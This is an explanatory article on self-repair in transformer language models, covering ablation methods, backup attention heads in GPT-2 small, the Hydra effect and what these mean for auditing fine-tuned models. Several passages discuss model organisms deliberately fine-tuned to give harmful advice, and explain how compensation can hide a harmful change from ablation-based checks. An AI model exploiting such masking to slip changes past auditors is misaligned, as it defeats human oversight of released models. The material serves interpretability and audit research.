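# How redundancy and self-repair hide the effect of changed parts in neural networks

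## How a component's importance is measured

Self-repair is the tendency of a neural network to keep its output nearly unchanged after someone removes one of its parts, because other parts change what they contribute. Researchers have studied it mostly in large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It undermines one of their standard ways of measuring a part's importance, which is to remove the part and see how much worse the output gets. When other parts make up for the loss, a part that normally contributes a lot can seem unimportant.

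This becomes a practical problem when someone has to approve a changed model. Suppose a company fine-tunes a trained language model, which means training it a little further on a small, specialised set of examples to give it a new skill or manner. An analyst compares the model's components before and after and finds one that has clearly changed. She removes that component from the new model, runs the usual test prompts and sees the same answers. She must now decide whether the change is harmless.

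Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied ten "model organisms", models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to, for example, hold a false belief or give harmful advice. In each one they picked the three internal directions most distinctive of the fine-tuned version and tested the effect of strengthening, weakening or deleting them. In most of the models, only the top-ranked direction had any systematic effect. In a Llama model that had become harmful after training on reckless advice about extreme sports, one of the three directions made no measurable difference to the harmful behaviour, and they counted it as a false positive. They may well be right, but a direction whose function other parts of the model can take over could have given the same result, at least in the deletion test.

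### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. At every token position it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token itself. Each layer computes something from the current vector, adds the result to it, and passes the sum to the next layer. In GPT-2 small, an old model that interpretability researchers still use often, this vector has 768 numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel, because every later layer can use what an earlier layer adds.

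A layer adds to the stream in two ways. Its attention heads move information between positions. A head gives a weight to each position up to the current one, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. In the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", a head at the last position could put most of its weight on the name and carry information about Wagner to the position where the model has to produce "baseball". The layer's other half, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons compares the stream with its own set of weights, produces a single number (its activation), and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons.

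A component is any part whose output researchers can change separately: a layer, a head, a neuron, or a direction in activation space. A direction is a pattern across the numbers in the stream that can be present more or less strongly.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector to a standard size (normalisation) and compares it with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and a further function turns the logits into probabilities. If one token's logit rises by 1 and the others stay the same, that token's odds are multiplied by about 2.7. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so researchers usually subtract the average logit before comparing two runs.

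In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) define model diffing as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so they expect its changes to be limited in scope and easier to understand than a whole model. One common tool is the crosscoder, which learns a shared dictionary of directions from the activations of both models and keeps a separate version of each entry for each model. If the base model's version of an entry has shrunk to zero length, fine-tuning appears to have created the entry. But when Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of a small Gemma model, they found that many entries the standard crosscoder marked as new were also in the base model, hidden by the crosscoder's training penalty.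 An analyst therefore has to check that an apparent change is real before asking whether it is harmless.

Her observation that the model gives "the same answers" also needs checking. An ablation can lower the logit of the top-scoring token without letting another token overtake it, so the text stays the same even though the logits have changed. Studies of self-repair therefore measure logits and not only finished answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses the same fact in a diffing method that looks for traces of fine-tuning in small logit shifts, which can appear even on text unrelated to the new behaviour.

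### What an ablation puts in place of the missing output

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else and letting the rest of the model run. The choice of replacement matters because the output can't be left blank, since later layers take the residual stream as input whatever it contains.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. A head may add roughly the same vector on every input, and the later layers have trained with that constant in place. Zero ablation removes this constant along with any information about the current prompt. Zeroing even an irrelevant component can therefore push later, relevant ones away from their normal inputs, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language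 Models for Faster Inference* (2024). In that paper's experiments, a model cut down by zero ablation had to keep more of its components to continue performing well.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. This keeps the part of the output that stays constant across those texts and removes what was specific to the prompt. Averaging over general text removes nearly everything about the task, while averaging over slightly altered versions of the test prompts (called counterfactual or corrupted inputs) removes only the information that the alterations changed. The average can also be a vector that the component never produces on any real input.

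Resample ablation avoids that last problem by replacing the component's output with its actual output from a run on a different text, but this adds noise. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts for each ablation. On average, the replacements reduced the ablated layer's own contribution to about zero, but individual replacements varied a lot. Although each replacement is itself a natural output, its combination with the rest of the current run may not be natural. Rushing and Nanda (2024) note in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that an ablated model can be in an internal state that no input would produce.

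*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) classes adding random noise as partial ablation, whereas zero, mean and resample ablation are meant to remove a component completely. The paper's own method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that least damages the model's predictions.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, use a single scale to compare how much different ablation methods remove. They pair each prompt with a counterpart of the opposite kind, for instance a true statement with a false one that differs only in the asserted attribute. On the scale, +1 is the component's normal value, −1 is its value on the counterpart, and 0 is the midpoint, where none of the difference is left. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, replacing the 6 with 4 removes the true/false signal exactly. Setting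 the neuron to zero overshoots to −2, so the later layers receive the signal for "false" at double strength. Resampling from another true statement might return another 6, which would remove nothing. All three operations count as "ablating the neuron", so an analyst who sees no effect should first check how far the replacement differed from the original output.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

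Because the residual stream is a sum, a logit splits into shares. Let c₁, c₂, … cₙ be the vectors that the components (and the initial token representation) added to the final stream at the position in question. Let w be the stored vector for the token of interest, including the normalisation step's learned weights, and let σ be the size by which normalisation divides. Then

logit = (c₁·w + c₂·w + … + cₙ·w) / σ

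up to a constant, in some models, on which the components have no influence. The catch is σ. The model computes it from the finished sum, so a change in any one vector alters it and with it every share. McGrath and colleagues deal with this by fixing σ at its value in the ordinary run. The shares are then independent of one another, and cᵢ·w/σ is the direct effect of component i: what it adds to the output itself.

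Many direct effects are negative. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the direct effects in eighteen models and found that the contributions pushing against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net total. A logit is therefore a small remainder after much larger contributions cancel. The phrase "important component" is also imprecise. In one model with the GPT-2 small architecture, Oskin found that about 53 neurons and attention channels carried ninety per cent of a prediction, but removing 13 was enough to change the answer, and eight could produce it alone with every other neuron and channel at that position set to zero.

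An ablation instead measures how the logit changes when a component's normal output is replaced with another value. McGrath and colleagues take their definitions from the theory of causal inference, and all of them concern this change.

The total effect is the change in the logit when everything after the component is free to respond. Ablating a head and rerunning the model measures it.

To measure the direct effect, the investigator makes the same replacement but holds every other component at its value from the ordinary run, so that only the replaced component's own contribution to the prediction can change. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next prediction, even if the model depends on it heavily, because its output can reach the last position only through attention heads.

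The indirect effect is measured the other way around, with the component keeping its normal output and the later components taking the values they would have had after the ablation. With σ fixed, the total effect is the direct effect of the replacement plus the indirect effect.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers in the 7-billion-parameter model they studied, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect on the logits. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a layer destroys its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and a later MLP layer uses the head's output to add another 0.3, then by this reasoning ablating the head should lower the logit by 0.8.

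The reasoning tacitly assumes that later components either build on the removed output or ignore it. The total effect of removing an attention head shrinks if a later component had been counteracting the head and stops when it is removed, or if a later component starts to supply what the head used to supply. McGrath and colleagues conclude that a weak response to ablation is poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

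### Self-repair as a number

Rushing and Nanda turned the discrepancy into a measurement. They ablate one attention head, record the change in the logit of the correct next token, and subtract the change in the head's own direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the total effect of ablating the head, and ΔDE is the part of it due to the change in the head's own direct effect. The method is resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text. That output contributes close to nothing to the correct token's logit, so ΔDE is roughly the negative of the head's original direct effect.

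In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Ablating the head would lower the logit by 0.5 if the rest of the model did not respond, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, the part of the loss that the rest of the model made up. The second row of the table below repeats this case, and the other rows apply the formula to invented figures.

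| Head's direct effect | Change in logit after ablation | Self-repair | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Nothing compensated |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Full compensation, and the ablation shows no effect |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcompensation |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components did worse without the head |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | The head had held the token down, and later components partly replaced that suppression |

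The last two rows show the same number for quite different events, so readers need the sign of the direct effect to interpret it. Rushing and Nanda call the case in the fifth row "breakage" and do not count it as repair.

Self-repair equals the summed changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, plus the effect of the change in σ, which the ablated model recomputes. This breakdown can be used to identify which components compensated for the ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) assesses repair in a similar way, by comparing the measured output with a baseline in which nothing responds to the removal.

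Rushing and Nanda found percentages such as the example's "60 per cent repaired" hard to use, because a given head has almost no direct effect on most tokens, and dividing by that near-zero effect gives absurd values. They mostly report results for the 2 per cent of tokens on which a head's direct effect is largest.

The formula measures only the repair of direct effects, which Rushing and Nanda call a strong limitation of their work. This limitation matters a good deal for model diffing. Some components contribute nothing directly to the logits and matter only because later layers use the information they supply. If another component supplies the same information after such a component is ablated, the logit and the direct effect both stay the same. The formula then gives zero self-repair, even though the other component has completely replaced the ablated one.

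### Inert, masked, or never activated

The analyst with the changed component and the unchanged answers could be looking at any of three situations.

The change may be inert, meaning it has no effect in any condition under consideration. For example, fine-tuning might have shifted a neuron's weights so that it adds a slightly different vector to the stream, along a direction that no later component uses and that does not affect any logit. Removing the neuron does not affect the output, even on other prompts or with other parts of the model missing.

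Or the change may have an effect that other parts mask when the analyst tests it alone on ordinary inputs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) states the general principle that self-repair makes a component's causal importance depend on which other components remain available. Ahmad and colleagues found neurons that looked inert in the intact model, or worked against its verdict on whether a statement was true, but began to support that verdict once the researchers disturbed another neuron strongly enough. Redundancy among directions can have a similar result. Barez and colleagues caution that finding a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests does not show that the model represents refusal only there. If the model also represents refusal elsewhere, deleting that direction may leave the refusals in place.

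In the remaining situation, the test inputs never activate the component. A neuron whose activation is already zero adds nothing to the stream, so setting it to zero changes nothing and leaves no loss for other parts to compensate for. If fine-tuning has taught the model to respond to a rare phrase, a test set without that phrase can't show whether the component that detects it matters. Rushing and Nanda observe that, even in ordinary models, a head has significant direct effects on only a small fraction of tokens. An average over general text can therefore make a specialised head look inactive.

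Kassem and colleagues examined a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences seemingly unrelated to animals. Strengthening or weakening the direction linked to this preference had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. When the prompt asked for the model's favourite animal, weakening the direction made the model stop mentioning cats and answer that it had no favourite. Inactivity can't fully explain the weak results on general prompts, because strengthening adds the direction even when the prompt doesn't activate it. Those prompts probably gave the model little occasion to use the direction even when it was present. Test inputs therefore need to activate a component and also call for what it supplies.

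An analyst can partly tell these situations apart using the quantities already defined. She can first compare the component's output on the test prompts with its replacement. If the two hardly differ, the ablation tested nothing, and she needs other prompts or another replacement. If they do differ, she can compute the direct effect. A large direct effect with an unchanged logit is strong evidence that something downstream compensated and masked the change. A direct effect near zero is harder to interpret, because the change may be inert, or it may act only through later components and have a substitute, which the self-repair formula does not detect. To distinguish these two cases, she has to use different inputs or remove other components at the same time.

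A single condition in which the component makes a difference is enough to show that the change is not inert, while any number of null results supports inertness only for the conditions tested. Even when compensation is clearly complete, the definition of importance remains open. Rushing and Nanda ask, but do not settle, whether a head with a high direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important and compensated for. For someone deciding whether to release a model, the answer depends on whether the compensation will still occur when the model is in use.

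## Backup attention heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) first noticed self-repair in language models while working out how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they describe giving the model prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the unfinished clause and John is its subject, so the researchers called the task indirect object identification. They made the prompts by filling 15 templates with random first names, places and objects.

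The measure was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name, so anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

### The three name movers

One way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this procedure through 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of the earlier heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Others carry this information to the last position, where it steers the attention of later heads away from "John". Three of those later heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then write the answer into the residual stream. Wang and colleagues called these three heads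 name movers. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

They found the three heads by measuring something close to each head's direct effect. They ran the model on a second sentence with three unrelated names, took one head's output from that run, and inserted it into the original run. The inserted output could reach the logits directly or through later MLP layers, but every other attention head kept its original output. Replacing the output of 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the margin sharply. Replacing that of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, because those two heads normally lower the right name's logit.

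Further checks supported calling these heads name movers. On average they put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and the more attention they paid to a name, the more their output raised its logit. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a single name. For the three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

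### The knockout that hardly mattered

Each class of head in the circuit had several members doing similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They removed the three known name movers at once by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. The average kept information about the sentence's grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but not about which name.

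The margin fell by only 5 per cent, to about 3.4, which surprised the researchers. It should have collapsed if these three heads had been the only ones supplying the name.

They then repeated the direct-effect measurement in the damaged model. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight that had an effect above 2 per cent and did not already belong to another class, and called them backup name movers. They describe the choice as arbitrary, and say that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. The eight are a mixed group:

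| Backup heads | Behaviour in the intact model |
| --- | --- |
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Much like the name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to both names and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to "John" and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" (the paper's main text has it copying the name, its appendix writing against it) |

Only the four heads in the first row look like spare name movers. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't respond to the knockout. All the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them adds its output, so removing 9.6 and 9.9 can't change what other heads in layer 9 do, and 10.0 comes too late to affect them. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 therefore write the same vector whether or not the name movers are present, and their share of the logits can change only through the final normalisation. An experiment on this circuit in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* left them out for that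 reason. Similarly, the four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not to the loss of 10.0. "Backup" in the original list therefore means any head that contributes noticeably after the knockout, even if the knockout didn't change what it writes.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had trained the model to compensate for missing parts, but they did not test this.

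The discovery of backup heads led the researchers to add a second test for their circuit. The usual test is to ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the circuit can still do the task alone. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the two heads that push against the answer, passed with an average margin within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 off. But when the researchers removed whole classes of heads from both the smaller circuit and the full model, the circuit did much worse, because the model had replacements that the circuit lacked. The second test, completeness, therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of this test. A search for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up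 to 3.09 logits apart, so the circuit was still missing some of the model's redundancy.

### What the backups are worth

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which ranks heads by how much more their removal matters once a given set is gone, remeasured the same circuit using zero ablation and a single sentence template. Removing the three primary heads lowered the intact model's margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11 per cent. This is a larger share than in the original study, but the two percentages are not strictly comparable because the ablation method and sentences differed. *ObserverBench* (2026), which uses the circuit to test methods for predicting the effects of interventions, also reproduced the backup behaviour by removing whole groups of heads.

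Removing the primary and backup heads together is more informative. The table's last column gives the interaction, which is the loss from removing them together minus the sum of their separate losses.

| Heads removed | Separate losses added up | Loss when removed together | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

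Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect roughly equals the sum. The extra damage appears only when both primary and backup heads are removed. Within either group there is hardly any interaction, and removing the heads together does slightly less damage than the sum, whereas redundancy would make it do more. An investigator who removed only the three primary heads together, to test whether they cover for one another, would therefore have concluded that all three were minor.

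Yet in the intact model, the primary heads directly contribute 2.52 logits to the margin, nearly as much as the whole margin. Applying the self-repair formula to the margin gives −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24 logits that the rest of the model compensates for.

The backups account for only about half of that. Their combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the primaries were removed, a gain of 1.11. The other 133 heads together went from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. *Conditional Co-Ablation* credits the backups with the compensation in its summary, although the other heads contributed just as much of it in the paper's own measurements. Part of the other heads' gain probably comes from heads 10.7 and 11.10, which suppress the right name less when the name movers are missing. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39 per cent of the self-repair on this task to those two heads.

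*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested whether the backups' response matters for the output by removing the primaries and then holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, well short of the 1.11 that the backups had gained. This is perhaps because other components adjust when the backups can't respond, and because some of the gain was due to normalisation.

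With all eleven heads removed, the margin is still about 1.27 and the right name still comes out ahead in 71 per cent of prompts, so the model has other ways of getting it. Some of the remaining margin may come from backups that the original list missed. Without removing anything, *Conditional Co-Ablation* searched for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it, and found two unlisted heads, 11.1 and 11.6. Later ablations suggested that they too help to compensate.

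### One backup head in detail

Head 10.6 is one of the four backups that resemble name movers. Like every head in layer 10, it reads the stream after layers 0 through 9 have added their outputs. In the intact model, the stream at the last position therefore already contains what 9.6 and 9.9 wrote, which is mostly "Mary".

The head computes a query vector from this stream and matches it against every earlier position to determine where to attend. It already puts 0.29 of its attention on "Mary", the correct name. That is about half the name movers' average in the original study, but far above the 0.03 that *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured for heads outside the two groups. But the head's direct contribution to the margin is only +0.07, measured by projecting its output onto the difference between the stored vectors for "Mary" and "John".

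When *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the three primary heads, the contribution of head 10.6 rose to +0.21, while that of a randomly chosen comparison head stayed near zero, at +0.01. Head 10.6 kept the same weights but received a different input, because the residual stream at the last position no longer contained the output of 9.6 and 9.9.

The missing output most likely affected the backup heads by changing their attention. According to *Copy Suppression*, the name movers' output causes the backup heads to attend less to the name that the name movers copied. Without that output, the backups attend to the name more and write it more strongly. They seem to respond to more than the presence of "Mary" in the stream, since intervening on the direction for that token alone did not reproduce the whole backup effect.

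Rushing and Nanda tested the dependence on input without removing the name movers. They gave the backup heads the earlier version of the stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to move names. So the same conditions activate both groups, but in the intact model the name movers run first and change the backups' input. This division of labour is also specific to this task, because on more general text Rushing and Nanda saw the backups moving names with nothing removed.

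A rise of 0.14 logits is almost exactly the average for the eight backup heads and tiny next to the 2.52 that the primary heads supplied. Only the sum of the eight rises makes a visible difference. Each backup is easy to overlook even in the damaged model, where removing one causes an average loss of 0.10 logits, compared with 0.05 when the primary heads are present.

### Heads that may have no backup

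The name movers sit near the end of the model and write an answer. It is less clear whether heads with other jobs also have backups. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that two common kinds, previous-token heads and induction heads, do not seem to benefit from self-repair. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before. An induction head uses these records to continue a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and "Harry" appears again, the induction head looks for a position recorded as following "Harry", finds "Potter" there, and raises its logit. Rushing and Nanda suggest that models may keep dedicated heads for such basic operations because they are needed on every prompt.

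The self-repair formula can't answer the question for previous-token heads, because it measures only direct effects and the relevant information in this example is stored at the earlier "Potter".

The name task offers some support for the observation. Its circuit includes induction heads, which here signal the position of the first "John". As a control, *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed these heads, and the margin fell by 1.34. Removing the heads that steer attention away from "John" lowered it by 1.31. Both losses are more than four times the loss from removing the name movers. A plausible reason is that the backup name movers depend on the same information from earlier layers as the primaries do, so they can replace the primaries but can't make up for losing the signal about which name to write. The figures don't exclude partial repair, since nobody knows how large the losses would have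 been if the rest of the model had not responded.

Other experiments show that models often have several induction heads. In the model examined in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), many heads became strong induction heads during training. The model solved its task with about 98 per cent accuracy both when only the strongest of them was left in place and when only the strongest was deleted. The paper concludes that the heads' contributions add up, and that the weaker ones together can make up for losing the strongest. This redundancy need not involve any reaction from the remaining heads. If several heads each push towards the right answer, and their combined push is more than the model needs, the model can lose one and still answer correctly.

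*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed five induction heads, a previous-token head and the larger group of connected heads to which they belong, in various combinations. The effects were not additive, which the paper interprets as a sign of redundancy. To remove a head, it replaced the head's output with its average over both prompts and positions. A separate average at each position could have preserved some of the previous-token head's information, because that head's function depends on position.

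*Conditional Co-Ablation* also removed the four strongest induction heads from eight other models, ranging from 160 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured how well the models continued repeated sequences of random tokens. Removing each model's next ten induction heads as well made the total loss 1.8 to 6.9 times as large as removing ten random heads instead. The weaker induction heads therefore contribute to this task once the strongest are gone, but this comparison doesn't show whether they contributed just as much before.

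Another test comes closer to measuring backup in the strict sense. After removing the induction heads, *Conditional Co-Ablation* held each remaining head in turn at its normal output and recorded how much worse the model did, which shows how much that head's response had been helping. The method's predictions of which heads would matter correlated weakly with these measurements (0.19), but the correlation was about the same for the name movers (0.20), which do have backups. For heads that detect repeated tokens, it was only 0.03. The induction result suggests that some heads do respond when induction heads are removed, though a correlation doesn't measure how much of the loss they recover. Rushing and Nanda's observation therefore looks doubtful for induction heads and remains untested for previous-token heads taken alone.

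## Compensation by later layers

McGrath and colleagues found behaviour similar to that of GPT-2 small's backup heads in a model more than fifty times larger, on a different task, when they removed whole layers instead of single heads. This suggests that the behaviour is not peculiar to one small model or to a task with only two plausible answers. They came across it while trying to automate the search for the components that carry out a task. Such a search ablates one component after another, so they began to check how the rest of the computation changes during the search.

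### The Hydra experiment

The model came from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements used to test methods for editing what a model knows. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops before the answer, like the earlier one about Honus Wagner's sport. For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, minus the average logit.

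They measured each attention and MLP layer's direct effect on that logit and the total effect of resample-ablating the layer. The direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, contrary to what they had expected. The two measurements also correlated poorly except in the late layers, so a layer's direct effect did not reliably predict the effect of ablating it.

If removing one layer's share of the logit lowers the logit by less than that share, other shares must have risen. To find them, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect in an ordinary run and again with one layer ablated. Ablating a layer doesn't change the inputs to earlier layers, so any compensation must come from later ones.

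In the main example in "The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations", ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute substantially more than it had in the intact model. The other later attention layers hardly changed. The paper names this effect after the mythical serpent that grew new heads when one was cut off, though a footnote acknowledges that the comparison is loose because the model still ends up worse off on average.

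Many MLP layers lowered the top token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The pattern of MLP contributions across the layers stayed the same, but the contributions were smaller. This also kept the logit higher than it would otherwise have been, although no MLP layer took over the ablated component's role.

McGrath and colleagues chose these examples from layers with high direct effects and call this evidence largely anecdotal. The examples also don't show what layer 20 replaces. It might restore only layer 18's direct effect on the final logit, or it might also supply information that layer 18 normally passes to other layers. The researchers note that distinguishing these possibilities would take experiments with several ablations at once.

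Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the compensation in GPT-2 small. The experiment also showed that dropout is not necessary, because the Chinchilla model compensated despite being trained without dropout or any random skipping of layers.

### Two toy functions

A later layer that steps in and a later layer that stops pushing down can have the same effect on an ablation score. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a model of one line. An input u sets an early component to x = u. The output y is the sum of that component and a later one, f, which can respond to both x and u:

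y = x + f(x, u)

They then give two functions f for which the total effect of setting x to zero is zero. In erasure, f = −x. In what they call self-repair, f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise. The table shows both cases for u = 2.

| Case | x | f(x, u) | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure, intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure, x removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair, x removed | 0 | 2 | 2 |

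In both pairs of rows, removing x has a direct effect of −2, f's response adds 2, and the output doesn't change. Rushing and Nanda's self-repair formula gives 2 in both cases, so it counts the end of erasure as repair, even though only the other function is called repair in the toy model.

Under erasure, y is 0 whether or not x is present, so x makes no net contribution as long as f keeps cancelling it. Under self-repair, y is 2 in both conditions, because x supplies the entire output in the intact model and f supplies it only after x is removed. Disabling f alone distinguishes the two cases, since y then rises from 0 to 2 under erasure but stays at 2 under self-repair.

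Real layers fall between these extremes. If f cancelled only 70 per cent of x, the intact output would be 0.6, and removing x would lower it to 0. This total effect of −0.6 is much smaller than the direct effect of −2, but still easy to see. The self-repair function is also cruder than anything in a real model. It adds the full 2 even if x only drops from 2 to 1, which would raise the output to 3.

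### How much of the loss comes back

To get from examples to statistics, McGrath and colleagues ablated every layer on all 1,209 prompts and added up the later responses. Write ΔDE for a layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the intact run, A for attention layers and M for MLP layers. For an ablation of attention layer k, the compensatory effect is

CE = [ΔDE(Aₖ₊₁) + … + ΔDE(A₃₂)] + [ΔDE(Mₖ) + … + ΔDE(M₃₂)]

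The MLP sum starts at k because each layer's MLP runs after its attention heads, so its output can change when they are ablated. When the ablated layer is an MLP, both sums start at k + 1.

In an invented example, attention layer 18 contributes 1.0 to the top token's logit. After layer 18 is ablated, attention layer 20's contribution rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and the combined contribution of the later MLP layers rises from −0.8 to −0.5. Making a negative contribution less negative compensates as much as raising a positive one by the same amount, so the compensatory effect is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0.

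The relation between a layer's direct effect and the response to its loss depended on the layer's depth. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect, but early layers have almost no direct effect, so the formula could measure little repair. The last layers have a direct effect but hardly any layers after them to respond. In the layers between, the direct effect and the response were closely correlated. The correlation was strongest at attention layer 23, where McGrath and colleagues report that compensation explains 92 per cent of the variance in the changes between the intact and ablated networks.

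That percentage measures how closely the points lie to a straight line fitted to the direct and compensatory effects across prompts, not the share of the loss that the model recovered. If later layers always restored exactly a tenth of what layer 23 had contributed, the fit would be perfect even though they repaired very little. The slope of the line measures the recovery. It was below one at every layer past 13, so on average the later layers did not make up the whole loss. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, they restored about 70 per cent of it.

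The source of the compensation also shifted with depth. For early ablations, changes in later attention layers contributed much more than changes in MLP layers. By layer 22 the MLP response was considerably more predictive, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers suppressing the top token less. The paper attributes the 92 per cent to "the Hydra effect", which it defines as a later attention layer increasing its contribution. However, the best-fitting layer shows very little of that effect and mostly shows reduced suppression by MLP layers.

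### Single heads on ordinary text

The earlier experiments used only factual prompts, which are a narrow kind of text, and removed whole attention layers, which is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda suspected that the results were messy partly because the ablations were so large, and they expected cleaner results from single heads. They ablated heads one at a time in several Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B. They used a million tokens from the Pile, the large, mixed collection of text used to train the Pythia models, for Pythia and GPT-2, and fewer tokens for Llama-7B.

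A plot of the heads in Pythia-1B shows each head's average direct effect against the average change in the correct token's logit after that head is ablated. The logit would fall by exactly the direct effect if there were no compensation, and would not change if compensation were perfect. Many heads lay between these two cases, so the rest of the model made up for only part of the loss. The same partial repair appeared across the model families and sizes tested, mainly for heads in the later layers, and its extent varied considerably between heads.

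Some of these heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where the attention heads and MLP run in parallel. No attention head or MLP comes after them, so the compensation there has to come from the final normalisation.

The averages were poor guides to individual tokens. Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted 5,000 tokens for each. On average, the model appeared to repair the loss of heads 22.11 and 20.6, but the repair on individual tokens ranged from almost none to more than the head had contributed. In the latter case, the model assigned the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. The average may therefore not match any individual token. For example, a head might contribute 0.5 to the logit on each of two tokens. If removing it lowers the logit by 0.5 on one token and raises it by 0.1 on the other, the average loss is 0.2. This gives an average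 repair of 60 per cent, although the repair was zero on the first token and 120 per cent on the second.

For the other two heads, 23.1 and 20.14, the direct effect barely predicted the effect of ablation. This is notable for 20.14, which has a sizeable direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda infer that the rest of the model may repair its loss nearly completely. They say their data rule out simple claims such as "late heads are 70 per cent repaired", and they doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

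Self-repair remained noisy even with smaller ablations. For someone analysing a fine-tuned model, this variation is a bigger problem than the average amount of repair. Later layers can compensate well for a removed component on average across a test set but fail to do so on particular tokens, and those may be the tokens that call for the new behaviour.

### What direct effects can't show about early layers

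Both surveys measure compensation at the logits, which partly accounts for the pattern of repair they find in later layers. Ahmad and colleagues argue that direct-effect measurements become less reliable the further a component is from the output, and that earlier studies could therefore find compensating components only in late layers. Two other experiments avoid this problem by using a different measure.

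Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted whole layers and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. This result would follow if later layers compensated for the changes, but also if the changed layers contributed little to most predictions. Accuracy alone isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

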